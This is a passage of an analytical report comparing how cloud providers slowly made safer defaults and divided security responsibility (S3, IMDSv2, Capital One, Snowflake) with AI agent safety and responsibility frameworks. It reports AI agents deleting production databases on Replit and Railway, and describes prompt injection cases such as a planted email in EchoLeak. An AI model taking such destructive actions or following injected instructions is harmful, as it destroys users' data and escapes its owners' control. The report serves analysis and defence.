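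Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-luna label the 72 incidents with harm in the wild again, without seeing the earlier labels, and it chose a different cause for 17 of them. In the worst case for the comparison with the cloud, all 17 would move out of wrong target and unchecked authority, leaving those two causes with 27 of the 72 incidents, or 38%. In the best case, all 17 would move in, raising their share to 85%. Real errors would partly cancel out, so the true share is probably nearer 61% than either extreme. The finding about attackers is less sensitive to relabeling. The new labels differed on that question for only six incidents, so the share without an attacker would stay between 78% and 94%.

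These ranges cover disagreement about labels but not mistakes in the reports. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records after checking better sources. Two other records conflicted with their sources. One said an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.

Better labels would need information that companies seldom publish. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need material such as the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and its browser history, which public reports usually leave out because it may be sensitive. Applying the three-question test also requires knowing what the agent's credentials allowed and whether its task required that access. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that reports of security incidents include an agent's permissions,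 tools and memory, but they found no reporting standard for agents that requires this.

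## How long safer defaults took in the cloud, and what that implies for agents

AWS began blocking public access by default on every new S3 bucket ten years after the first large scan of open buckets. Some companies that host agents' work have changed a dangerous default within months of an accident. How quickly a default changes depends largely on who runs the software. A company can change its own service for everyone at once, but it has to wait for customers to update or replace software they run themselves.

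### From the first scan to a default for new buckets

*Amazon S3 Users Exposing Data to Public Due to Bad 'Bucket' Settings* (Prince, 2013) reported Rapid7's scan in March 2013. The Rapid7 researcher who ran the scan wrote in Help Net Security's *Thousands of Amazon S3 buckets left open exposing private data* that the buckets' owners, not Amazon, had caused the exposure. Amazon first responded by warning people. According to CRN's *Amazon S3 Users Exposing Sensitive Data, Study Finds*, it contacted firms whose sensitive data had turned up in the scan and worked with Rapid7 on clearer documentation.

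Amazon added warnings to its web console in November 2017, a change that AWSInsider's *AWS Buckles Down on S3 Security with Encryption, Access Improvements* (2017) links to a series of earlier exposures. The console now labeled each public bucket and listed those buckets first, but this helped only if someone opened the page and knew whether the bucket should be public. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* concludes that the warnings did not seem to work. The following July, AUSCERT (2018), an Australian computer emergency team, was still passing on Amazon's request that customers check their buckets.

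In November 2018 AWS released Block Public Access, which has four switches, two for access control lists and two for bucket policies. In each pair, one switch rejects new settings that would make something public, and the other cancels the effect of public settings already in place. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, an administrator can turn the switches on for a whole account, including its existing buckets, and changing one bucket's settings cannot then override them.

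From then on, buckets created in the web console had all four switches on, but those created by programs did not until April 2023. AWS's *Heads-Up* had announced the later change in December 2022.

| Step | Date | Time since Rapid7's scan |
|---|---|---|
| Label for public buckets in the console | November 2017 | 4 years 8 months |
| Account-wide block as an option, and as the default for buckets made in the console | November 2018 | 5 years 8 months |
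| Block as the default for all new buckets | April 2023 | 10 years 1 month |

A company that created its buckets with scripts therefore waited almost four and a half years longer for the safer default than someone using the website. Coding agents also work mostly through typed commands and programming interfaces, so a safeguard that exists only on a website does not protect against their mistakes.

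### The hardened metadata service

AWS reacted faster to the Capital One intrusion, releasing a hardened metadata service, IMDSv2, eight months later, in November 2019. But customers then waited just as long as they had before for the safer option to become the default.

The original version gave out a machine's credentials in reply to one ordinary web request, which Capital One's firewall could relay. IMDSv2 requires a program to first get a secret token by sending a PUT request, a type that websites rarely use, and then include that token when it requests credentials. According to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, the vast majority of misconfigured firewalls do not pass on PUT requests. The service also refuses a token to any request with a header that relay servers usually add. By default, the reply containing the token can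 travel only one step across a network, so it cannot leave the machine.

AWS left both versions of its metadata service switched on, so an attacker could keep using the old one until the machine's owner turned it off. Dylan Katz, a security engineer quoted in The Daily Swig's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services*, welcomed the change but wished it had been the default before incidents like Capital One.

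AWS then changed the default in stages, which its *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) lists. Amazon's own version of Linux used IMDSv2 by default from March 2023, and quick launches from the console required it from that November. In March 2024, AWS added a setting that lets an administrator make IMDSv2 the default for new machines in an account (AWS, 2024). From mid-2024, newly released machine types were to accept only IMDSv2 unless the customer turned the old version back on.

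That last step came about four and a half years after IMDSv2 appeared, almost the same wait as for the public access block, and it did not cover types of machine already on sale. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, noted that new machines often still accepted both versions.

Two repairs by one company are weak evidence for a general rule, but both probably took so long because customers' programs relied on the old behaviour and a new default would have broken some of them. AWS announced the 2023 storage change nearly four months ahead and told customers to review their scripts. It kept the old metadata service for customers whose tools still needed it.

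### What customers did with the new settings

Few customers adopted IMDSv2 while it was only an option. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) found that 93% of its customers' rented machines still accepted the old kind of request almost three years after IMDSv2 launched. Datadog reports that the share accepting only IMDSv2 rose from 7% in 2022 to 21% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and about half in 2025. The increase came as AWS was introducing its partial defaults.

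In 2024, Datadog found that 70% of machines had used only IMDSv2 in the previous two weeks, but just 32% enforced it. Nearly four in ten machines therefore remained exposed even though their owners could apparently have turned off the old version, IMDSv1, without breaking anything.

The share of S3 buckets open to the public changed much less. Datadog put it at 2% in 2022, 1.5% in 2023 and 1.48% in 2024. The early fall may not be real, because the 2022 study covered far fewer organisations and may have defined "public" differently. It is more surprising that the share barely changed from 2023 to 2024, because the share of buckets with a public access block rose from 73% to 79% over the same period. Most of the new blocks probably went to buckets that nobody would have made public. Some public buckets serve websites, so the right share is not zero. In 2025, Tafani-Dereeper described adoption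 of the blocks as plateauing.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, improved more. The share of its containers (the equivalent of buckets) that were public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year, and during that period Microsoft began blocking public access by default on new storage accounts. The new default didn't close existing public containers. If they had all stayed open, the total number of containers would have had to nearly double to lower the share that much. Probably some owners closed theirs, or Datadog's mix of customers changed.

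Old access keys have become a larger problem. Datadog's November 2026 edition has figures for long-lived keys, but not for public buckets or IMDSv2. Among AWS users with an active key, the share whose key was more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google Cloud service accounts, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. AWS doesn't make these keys expire by default.

That rise could have happened without any growth in the number of old keys, because if companies create fewer new keys, the ones that remain will be older on average. Among organisations that use GitHub's build system with AWS, the share relying only on temporary credentials for it rose from 37% in 2024 to 54% in 2026. Even so, many owners are leaving old keys in place. According to Datadog (2025), the share of AWS users with a key more than a year old was 60% in 2024 and 59% in 2025.

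Customers also tend to keep an unsafe default. Azure Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models, creates long-lived keys with each new resource, so developers get a key they could paste into a file even if they never asked for one. In Datadog's data, 97% of organisations keep that setting. On Amazon Bedrock, only 17% of organisations use the equivalent keys. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts organisations that leave keys available and the second counts those that use them.

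### Why old resources stay exposed

A default sets only the starting value for new resources, so the 2023 change left every existing bucket as it was. Likewise, enforcing IMDSv2 across an account doesn't affect machines already running with the old version, according to AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*. AWS presumably wanted to avoid breaking working websites and programs.

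S3's automatic setting protects only new buckets. Administrators can protect existing ones too by turning on the account-wide block from 2018, and AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025) describes a single policy that extends the block to all of a company's accounts.

Without such a setting, old resources become safe only as their owners change or replace them. Here is an illustration with an invented rate. Suppose a company replaces 20% of its resources each year, picked at random, and every replacement starts with the safe setting. After three years the share covered is:

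1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%

Reaching 90% would take just over ten years.

Real companies are likely to do worse, because replacement is not random. Suppose half of a company's resources are test machines, and it replaces 40% of them each year. The other half are old systems that it never replaces. The company still replaces 20% of everything in the first year, but only 39% is covered after three years, and the share can never pass 50%.

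Some replacements also start with the old setting, perhaps because engineers launch them from old templates. In Datadog's 2024 data, 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks accepted only IMDSv2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. If only 42% of replacements were safe, a company replacing a random 20% of its machines each year would have the safe setting on about 20% of them after three years, compared with 49% if every replacement were safe.

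Growth can raise the percentage of protected buckets without reducing the number of unprotected ones. A company that starts with 1,000 unprotected buckets and each year replaces 20% of those remaining with protected ones still has 512 unprotected after three years. If it has also added 1,000 new protected buckets, 74% of its buckets are protected, but an intruder can still look for the 512 that aren't.

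### Repairs made for agents so far

Several repairs for agents are already defaults, but some of them still depend on users to update.

| Product | Repair | Option or default | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Authorisation in the specification, from March 2025 | Option | Whoever builds or runs each server |
| Replit | Separate development and production databases, announced after the July 2025 deletion | Default | Replit |
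| OpenClaw | No running without authentication, in versions since about the end of January 2026 | Default | Each user, by updating |
| Railway | A 48-hour delay on deletions through its programming interface, added after the April 2026 deletion | Default | Railway |
| Railway | Short-lived tokens limited to chosen projects, through its MCP server | Option | Each customer, who must also revoke old tokens |

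MCP gained its protective option four months after Anthropic published the protocol, while S3, which launched in 2006, had no account-wide block for twelve years. But MCP's protection is still optional, as IMDSv2 was in 2019, and a developer who uses the usual starter tool still creates an open server.

OpenClaw's developers moved fastest, requiring authentication within days of the first reports of exposed assistants. As with old buckets, the new requirement could not reach copies already installed, because the developers cannot remotely change an assistant on someone's rented server. Most of the exposed assistants were still running older versions in early February.

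Railway's 48-hour delay at first covered only deletions on its website, just as AWS's block was at first the default only in the console. AWS took almost four and a half years to extend that default to programs, while Railway took a few months at most after PocketOS lost its database to extend its delay. The delay is part of Railway's service, so it presumably protects old volumes as well as new ones, even from deletion with a forgotten token. Delaying deletions also breaks very little, whereas blocking public access to an old bucket can take down a website.

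Replit's fix removed the cause that Wang and colleagues later confirmed in their reconstruction, but it protects only databases on Replit. Nine months after the Replit deletion, an agent deleted a production database on Railway. AWS's change to the S3 default reached all its customers. But agents work across many companies' platforms, and each company has to make its own fix, often after its own accident.

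### Reasons to expect faster repair

Many agent deployments don't last long. About two-fifths of the MCP servers in one of Padilla's July scans were gone three days later, a much faster turnover than the 20% a year in the illustration. If new servers required a login by default, most of the open servers might disappear within months. Without that change, a developer who restarts a server from the same starter tool recreates the same fault.

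Vendors can draw on experience with expiring credentials, blocks on public access and delayed deletion, which all existed before agents, but that experience does not guarantee safer defaults for agents. Microsoft began blocking public access to new Azure storage accounts in November 2023, yet Azure Foundry still issues permanent keys by default.

A stronger reason is that less software depends on the unsafe behaviour. Before AWS changed S3's default, it had to consider programs its customers had built over more than a decade. MCP is two years old, so a stricter default would break fewer programs now than in five years, when more companies will have connected their systems to it.

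Model developers can also improve the model that makes the agent's decisions. A newer model may handle an old hazard better with no change in the agent's settings, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Wang and colleagues' tests. But a better model only lowers the chance of harm, and it doesn't secure a server that requires no login.

### Reasons to expect slower repair

Self-hosting is the largest obstacle, because people install OpenClaw and many MCP servers on their own machines, where no vendor can change a setting for them. Many of them are not engineers, and some may forget that the assistant is running. A large company can use one policy to block public access to every S3 bucket it owns, but that policy does not cover an assistant that an employee set up on a rented server.

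Users also remove safeguards that get in their way. The public access block lasts because it rarely does, as most applications, according to AWS, do not need public buckets. An approval step can interrupt an agent's user many times a day. Zhong and colleagues found that people turned off sandboxes because they got in the way, and Cruz saw OpenClaw users work around the block on remote connections. Separate databases and delayed deletion should last longer than approval steps, because users notice them only when something has gone wrong.

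A safe default can make an agent less useful at the task its owner bought it for. A storage bucket's main job is to store files, and it does that equally well when it is private. An assistant that needs permission to send email or run commands is safer, but some users will feel that they are doing the work themselves. Vendors compete for those users, so they have a reason to offer a mode with fewer checks.

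### Predictions that later evidence can check

The following predictions assume that hosted services will change quickly after publicised accidents and that self-hosted software will change slowly. The thresholds are rough judgements.

1. **MCP logins.** If MCP took as long as S3 to go from an option to a default, it would get there around August 2029. It will probably be sooner. By the end of 2028, the usual starter tools should create a server with a login unless the developer turns it off.

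2. **Open MCP servers.** A scan by Padilla's method in July 2027 will probably still find that at least 15% of confirmed servers let anyone use their tools without a credential, compared with 23% in 2026, because turnover cannot help much until the starter tools change.

3. **Deleted databases.** In 2027 an agent will probably delete a production database on a platform other than Replit or Railway, and the case will reach the news. If the platform's own design contributed to the loss, the company will probably change a default within six months.

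4. **Old cloud keys.** Datadog's 2027 study, if it repeats the measure, will probably find that at least 30% of AWS users with active keys have one more than three years old. Keys from 2024 that nobody has revoked will pass that age during the year, and no default will remove them.

5. **Approval steps.** A study like Majeed and colleagues' at the end of 2028 will probably find that less than half of MCP applications make a person approve each tool call, compared with 37% in theirs. A much higher share would be good evidence that users tolerate interruptions better than the record of agents so far suggests.

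## How responsibility for cloud breaches was divided

AWS's two slow repairs each followed an argument about who had caused the problem. The researcher who first scanned for open buckets blamed their owners, and Amazon blamed Capital One's firewall for the theft of the bank's data. The cloud industry addresses such arguments in writing with the shared responsibility model. In the two cases that best tested the model, the breaches of Capital One and of Snowflake's customers, the customers paid most of the penalties and settlements, but the provider later changed its product.

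### Who secures what

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and customers responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services. Customers secure their data, the programs they install and the settings that control who has access.

The customer's share of responsibility depends on the type of service. A customer who rents a machine from AWS has to patch its operating system, maintain every program on it and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. An S3 customer has less to do, because AWS runs the operating system and the storage software, but still chooses the permissions and encryption options. With finished software, such as web-based email, the provider runs the application as well. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* says that customers always remain responsible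 for their data, their accounts, access management and the devices they connect with.

| Duty | Rented machine | Managed storage, such as S3 | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system and its patches | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| The main program | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Accounts and permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer |
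| The data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Open buckets, leaked keys and overly broad roles all fall under the last two rows. A company that moves from rented machines to finished software no longer has to patch servers, but it is still responsible for the tasks that lead to misconfiguration breaches when done wrong.

### Why the division was workable

The cloud provider and the customer can each do their part without knowing much about the other's, because the layers are separate. AWS lists patching as a duty both sides have in "completely separate contexts". AWS patches its infrastructure, the customer patches its own systems, and neither has to wait for the other. After a breach, investigators can usually tell which layer failed.

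Customers can also see and change the settings they are responsible for. The owner of an S3 bucket can read its policy, compare it with the company's rules and correct it within minutes, and a program can do the same for thousands of buckets. Without such settings, customers would be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

The provider's behaviour also has to be stable. A bucket policy that keeps strangers out today will keep them out next month, so an engineer can test it once and rely on it. Providers change their services, but they usually give notice, as AWS did before it changed the default settings for new buckets in 2023.

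Customers could sometimes see a setting without knowing that it was unsafe. Evan Johnson of Cloudflare told Krebs on Security that people without specialised knowledge of AWS would not find the weakness behind the Capital One breach in any critical configuration guide. Rich Mogull, who founded a cloud security company, said that businesses often put software developers in charge of moving to the cloud, and that these developers might know less about security than they should.

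### Capital One: Amazon, the regulator and the courts

Amazon told Krebs on Security that its identity system, metadata service and firewall product had not caused the Capital One breach in any way. It blamed a misconfigured firewall, "not the underlying infrastructure". This closely follows the shared responsibility model, since Capital One ran the open-source firewall itself. Amazon also listed services that could have helped the bank, most of which customers had to choose separately.

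Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in August 2019. According to GeekWire, he asked how many customers had suffered the same kind of attack, server-side request forgery, in the previous two years. He also asked about a Netflix engineer who had reportedly asked Amazon for better protection and received no satisfactory response.

Stephen Schmidt, AWS's chief information security officer, replied on 13 August. CRN quotes his letter as saying that request forgery "was not the primary factor" and that a misconfiguration was to blame. CIO Dive reports that Schmidt knew of no other "noteworthy" cases but thought customers might not have told AWS about a small number. He also said that AWS would start scanning the internet for customers' firewalls, a check that customers would ordinarily make themselves under the shared responsibility model.

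In October, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Amazon. They argued that the company "knew, or should have known" about the weakness and so shared responsibility for the theft (*Wyden and Warren to FTC*, Senator Ron Wyden's office). According to CIO Dive, they cited a researcher's public demonstration of the attack in 2014, another researcher's warning to AWS in August 2018, and the mandatory protections that Google and Microsoft already had.

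An AWS spokesperson responded, in The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers*, that request forgery was one of many later steps and that the intruder could have used other methods. This is hard to reconcile with the Krebs on Security account, in which the intruder obtained the credentials through the forged request. The FTC confirmed receiving the senators' letter but did not comment on a possible investigation. In November AWS released its hardened metadata service. The release confirmed that AWS could change the design, though it was not an admission of fault.

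The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million because the bank had not assessed the risks effectively before moving major systems to the cloud and had not corrected the deficiencies promptly (OCC, 2020). The regulator also found fault with some of the bank's network security controls, according to Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020).

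Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes the penalty against Capital One as the first significant one imposed on a bank over a data breach. According to ORX News, Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to give the Federal Reserve a plan to improve oversight of its risk management. The OCC mainly faulted the bank's planning, which no cloud provider could have done for it.

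Customers sued both Capital One and Amazon, according to Tycko & Zavareei's *$190 Million Settlement in Capital One Data Breach Multi-District Litigation*. After a hearing on 8 September 2022, the court approved the $190 million settlement in its *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). Law360's *$190 Million Settlement of Capital One Data Breach Suit Receives Final Approval* (2022) reports that the judge found the amount comparable to settlements in similar cases. It comes to less than $2 for each of the roughly 98 million Americans affected. Because the case settled, no trial determined how much of the fault, if any, was Amazon's.

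### The thefts from Snowflake's customers

Snowflake runs a cloud service where companies store and analyse data. In April 2024, thieves began signing in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the number of affected organisations at about 165. Malware had collected the passwords from computers that did not belong to Snowflake. Some had been stolen as early as 2020 and still worked.

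The accounts also lacked multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Without it, a stolen password was enough to sign in. The customers had not restricted which network addresses could connect, either.

According to Microsoft's list, all of this was the customers' responsibility. Mandiant traced every incident it handled to a customer's credentials and found no evidence of a break-in at Snowflake. But TechTarget reports that Snowflake had issued a joint statement with Mandiant and another security company, CrowdStrike, so Mandiant was not a detached observer. The statement disclosed that a thief had also entered a former Snowflake employee's demonstration accounts, which held no sensitive data.

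People whose data was stolen sued both Snowflake and its customers. By October 2024 there were 45 lawsuits in eight federal districts, and plaintiffs alleged that the thefts affected more than 500 million people. Snowflake opposed combining the cases, arguing that these were separate breaches involving each customer's own login details. The US Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation rejected that argument and sent the cases to one judge in Montana. In its *Transfer Order* (2024), the panel noted that most plaintiffs considered Snowflake's MFA policies a critical factor, and it found "unresolved questions" about the limits of Snowflake's shared responsibility model.

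Some of Snowflake's customers settled first. Advance Auto Parts, a car parts retailer, paid $10 million, and Neiman Marcus, a department store company, paid $3.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025). Two months later, the court dismissed the claims that the plaintiffs in those suits had brought against Snowflake, at the request of both sides. The *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) covers the Advance Auto plaintiffs, and the court's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation* page lists a similar order for the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs.

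Snowflake had less success against the other lawsuits. *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach* (Grande, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the judge refused to dismiss negligence claims against Snowflake and two of its customers, Ticketmaster and LendingTree, or to send them to arbitration. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that parents and students in Los Angeles, whose school district was another victim, could also proceed with their claims. These rulings suggest that a provider cannot always escape a lawsuit by pointing to a setting the customer could have changed, though they do not establish that Snowflake was at fault.

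Snowflake has since decided to take that choice away from its customers. In June 2024 it was "developing a plan to require" MFA, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*. Snowflake then made MFA the default for accounts created from October 2024 and promised to block all password-only sign-ins by November 2025.

Snowflake then postponed the deadline. Its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* schedules the last stage for August to October 2026 and exempts trial accounts and "reader" accounts. *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (Snowflake, 2026) adds that customers with complex systems can ask for more time. Part of the difficulty was the same as at AWS, because many customers had programs that signed in with a password and would stop working without one.

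Even with the delay, Snowflake's schedule ends about two and a half years after the first thefts, while AWS took about four and a half years each time it made an option the default. Snowflake's change also goes further, because it covers existing users, who cannot simply turn it off.

### The 99% forecast

The figure that people usually cite for customers' share of responsibility for cloud failures is a forecast by Gartner, a research and advisory company, that through 2025 "99% of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault". *Is the Cloud Secure?* (Panetta, 2019) lists it among Gartner's predictions and gives no data to support it.

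Gartner's earlier versions of the forecast gave a slightly lower number. IT World Canada's *Why cloud security is everyone's business* quotes one that put the customer's share at 95% through 2020. Gartner (2018) predicted it would be at least 95% through 2022.

The forecast would be hard to check because investigators record how an intruder got in, not whose fault it was. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) found that 16% of the 2024 intrusions whose origin Mandiant could identify began with stolen credentials, up from 10% the year before. These figures cover all kinds of computer systems, not only the cloud. The Snowflake thefts would count as stolen credentials whether one blames the customers for not turning on MFA or Snowflake for not requiring it.

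Good evidence still indicates that customers made most of the immediate mistakes. S3 buckets were private unless someone made them public, and the Snowflake thieves used customers' passwords. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* states that Google's infrastructure remains secure while attackers exploit unpatched software and loose firewall rules that customers manage. Google has an interest in saying so, but the Capital One and Snowflake cases fit the same pattern.

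Anton Chuvakin, a former Gartner analyst, accepts the 99% figure but argues in Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021) that it means something needs fixing, because providers have more money, knowledge and staff for security than their customers do. He also explains that the percentage is a bad target, because a company could reduce its own share of the blame by choosing an incompetent provider, and a more careful provider would raise the customer's share to 99.99%.

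Chuvakin prefers "shared fate", in which the provider gives customers a secure starting set-up, guides them as they use it and helps with insurance. Google now uses the same phrase, and Snowflake describes its MFA requirement as part of a "shared destiny model". Snowflake accepted some inconvenience to its customers by requiring MFA, so the requirement is better evidence of a change in attitude than either phrase.

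The strongest support for Chuvakin's view is that so many customers made the same mistake. Years after AWS released its hardened metadata service, for example, nearly all the machines in Datadog's study still accepted the old kind of request. When nearly all customers leave the same weakness open, the product's design is a more likely explanation than carelessness. Outsiders cannot tell whether Snowflake's 165 victims were unusually careless or fairly typical, because the company declined to say how many of its customers used MFA, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

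The provider is best placed to prevent a failure when one setting suits almost all customers. Few companies have a good reason to protect millions of customer records with only a password, and Snowflake can require more than that from all of them. But a provider cannot choose a setting that depends on the customer's business. AWS could harden its metadata service, but it could not know that Capital One's firewall did not need access to credit card applications, so the bank had to determine that itself.

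### Duties that neither side performs

Sometimes neither the cloud provider nor the customer acts because each assumes the other will. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warned in *Is a misunderstanding of shared responsibility leaving gaps in your cloud security?* (October 2025) that such assumptions can leave gaps where their duties overlap.

Backups are the clearest example. A guide for small businesses from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes a case in which a customer accidentally deletes a file or a criminal deletes it. The provider may back up files automatically, sell backups as an extra or leave them to the customer. Existing backups may not include everything, and they may not be protected from deletion, as PocketOS discovered.

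Responsibility for detecting intruders is also unclear. IBM calls the division of this work inherently ambiguous and says customers often misjudge where the provider's duties end. A provider can see unusual activity but may not know whether the customer intended it. Amazon offered a service that could warn customers such as Capital One about unusually large data transfers, but customers had to turn it on.

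The Australian guide advises customers to read how duties are divided for each service they use, and to prefer providers that take on more of the work. It recommends services that need little or no set-up, include security measures at no extra cost and come with warnings about the risks of changing a default. It also states that customers cannot pass on the risk of losing their data, whatever the provider agrees to do.

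## How far shared responsibility carries over to agents

The cloud's shared responsibility model divides duties between two parties, but an AI agent often involves four companies. One trains the underlying model, another builds the software around it, a third hosts the systems the agent acts on, and a fourth deploys the agent. In mid-2026, two industry groups published frameworks for dividing the duties among them.

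### Five layers and one accountable party

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, separates an AI system into five layers. Its main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, although a layer can contain several components. Anthropic, Meta, Cisco and IBM contributed to the framework, which the coalition's board approved on 26 May.

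| Layer | What it covers | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Company rules and legal duties on the use of AI | The organisation that deploys the system |
| Information | Data the system learns from or can read | The deploying organisation and the model provider |
| Application | The product, its tools and its safeguards | The application developer and the agent-platform provider |
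| Platform | The computing services that run the model | The platform provider and the model provider |
| Model | Training, testing and documenting the model | The model provider |

In one worked example, a prompt injection gets past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider has to keep customers' processes separate, which limits the damage. The application developer should have checked the inputs and kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The company that deployed the chatbot should have decided which data it could read.

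In its summary of the framework, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) argues that the framework replaces an argument about fault with the practical questions of which controls failed and who has to fix them. This approach works well for EchoLeak. In finished software, the framework makes the application developer accountable for documents the model retrieves, so dealing with the planted email was Microsoft's responsibility, and only Microsoft could fix the problem.

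The division also depends on how independently the agent works. The framework has six levels of autonomy, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. If the software only supplies information, or a person starts each action, the user or the deploying organisation is accountable. If a person approves the agent's plans or supervises its work, accountability for its behaviour moves to the application developer. If a person handles only exceptions or reviews the results afterwards, the developer shares accountability with the agent-platform provider. The deploying organisation must always set the agent's limits.

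Customers could benefit from carelessness under this sliding scale. A company that turns off approval steps gives its agent more autonomy, which shifts accountability for the agent's behaviour towards its vendors, even though they did not make that choice. The scale also contradicts the framework's own principle, because two companies share accountability for the most autonomous agents. Another table lists the application layer on rented infrastructure as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed", so the customer and the provider could dispute who is responsible for it.

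The framework requires that a person always be able to stop an autonomous agent. In its sample timetable, an incident commander halts an agent within about ten seconds of a safety violation. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so even a team that met this target might have been too late.

The Coalition leaves penalties and liability to law and contracts. It advises organisations that run fully autonomous agents to get accountability clauses from the suppliers of their agent platforms.

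### 247 objectives and an agent owner

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, starts with a list of controls and then works out what each company has to do about them. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a list of 247 control objectives in 18 domains, which incorporates the Alliance's existing list for cloud services. Much of it has little to do with AI. When the Alliance compared its list with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, it found that AIUC-1 leaves 97 of the objectives (39%) to general security standards. Those objectives cover matters such as buildings, staff and business continuity, and the cloud's division of duties can presumably still apply to them.

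The objectives apply to five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, "orchestrated service provider" (a platform that connects models to a company's systems), application provider and AI customer. One objective can create work for several of them. For example, for the objective that requires "security boundaries for agents", the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) directs auditors to check a model's built-in guardrails, its published limits on use in agents, and the provider's monitoring for misuse.

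The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) require more technical measures for the same objective. A platform should limit each token to one agent, run agents in isolated environments and be able to freeze one that misbehaves. Customers' duties under the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) are mostly organisational. They should train staff, assess the risks of each agent tool before approving it, and monitor its use. Elsewhere, the same guidelines require customers to enforce least privilege. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) make companies that build finished applications accountable for controls in their own products and infrastructure.

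At least one objective requires something nobody can yet guarantee. Under it, model providers should have mechanisms that let a model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data, but David C argued that a language model has no place to enforce such a rule. Auditors can check that a provider trains for the distinction and tests it against attacks, but a provider could pass that audit and still sell a model that sometimes follows instructions planted in the data.

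The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that it designed its list of controls for AI services in general, but agents also remember past work, pass tasks to other agents and use tools that belong to other organisations. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), released on 22 June, therefore assigns the controls across ten layers of an agent system. Its *AI Agents* (2026) describes these layers, from infrastructure to governance. The responsibility model also introduces an "Agent Owner", who is accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability.

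Naming an owner gives an injured person someone to approach first, but it doesn't give the owner control over the model. If the hotel owned its email agent, it would be responsible for a reply that revealed another guest's name, although only the model's developer could retrain the model.

Despite their differences, both frameworks assign responsibility for the model to its provider and responsibility for access to the customer. Backslash Security reports that Anthropic's own four-layer division also makes the provider responsible for the model. Responsibility is harder to assign when the model and the customer's permissions together cause the harm.

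### The cloud's three conditions

Shared responsibility worked in the cloud because the layers were separate, customers could see and change their own settings, and the provider's side stayed stable. Agents only partly meet these conditions.

An agent's model, software and permissions jointly produce each action, whereas an open bucket usually has one wrong setting that its owner can correct. Wang and colleagues saw less harm when they removed a hazard and when they used a newer model, and OpenAI saw less when it changed the surrounding instructions and software. After an accident, the customer, the software company and the model provider may each be right that a change by one of the others would have prevented it.

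Sometimes no layer fails in the usual sense. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) gives the example of an agent with proper access to customer records and email that sends sensitive records to the wrong person. The article proposes dividing duties by stage of the decision instead of by technology layer. A company would name an owner for the original request, the authority it gave the agent, the action, the consequences and the recovery. This fits agents better than layers alone, but naming an owner for each stage would take far more work than reading a provider's standard table.

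Customers can still read an agent's permissions, remove its tools and revoke its tokens. They cannot inspect a model in the same way, and even a company that downloads a model sees only a vast collection of numbers. Customers can test a model instead, but ruling out rare mistakes takes many tests. Suppose an agent makes a destructive mistake in one task out of 5,000, the invented rate used earlier. The chance that n independent tests all go well is 0.9998^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than this, a company needs enough clean tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

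n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9998) ≈ 15,000

Few customers could run 15,000 realistic tests, so most depend on what the provider publishes.

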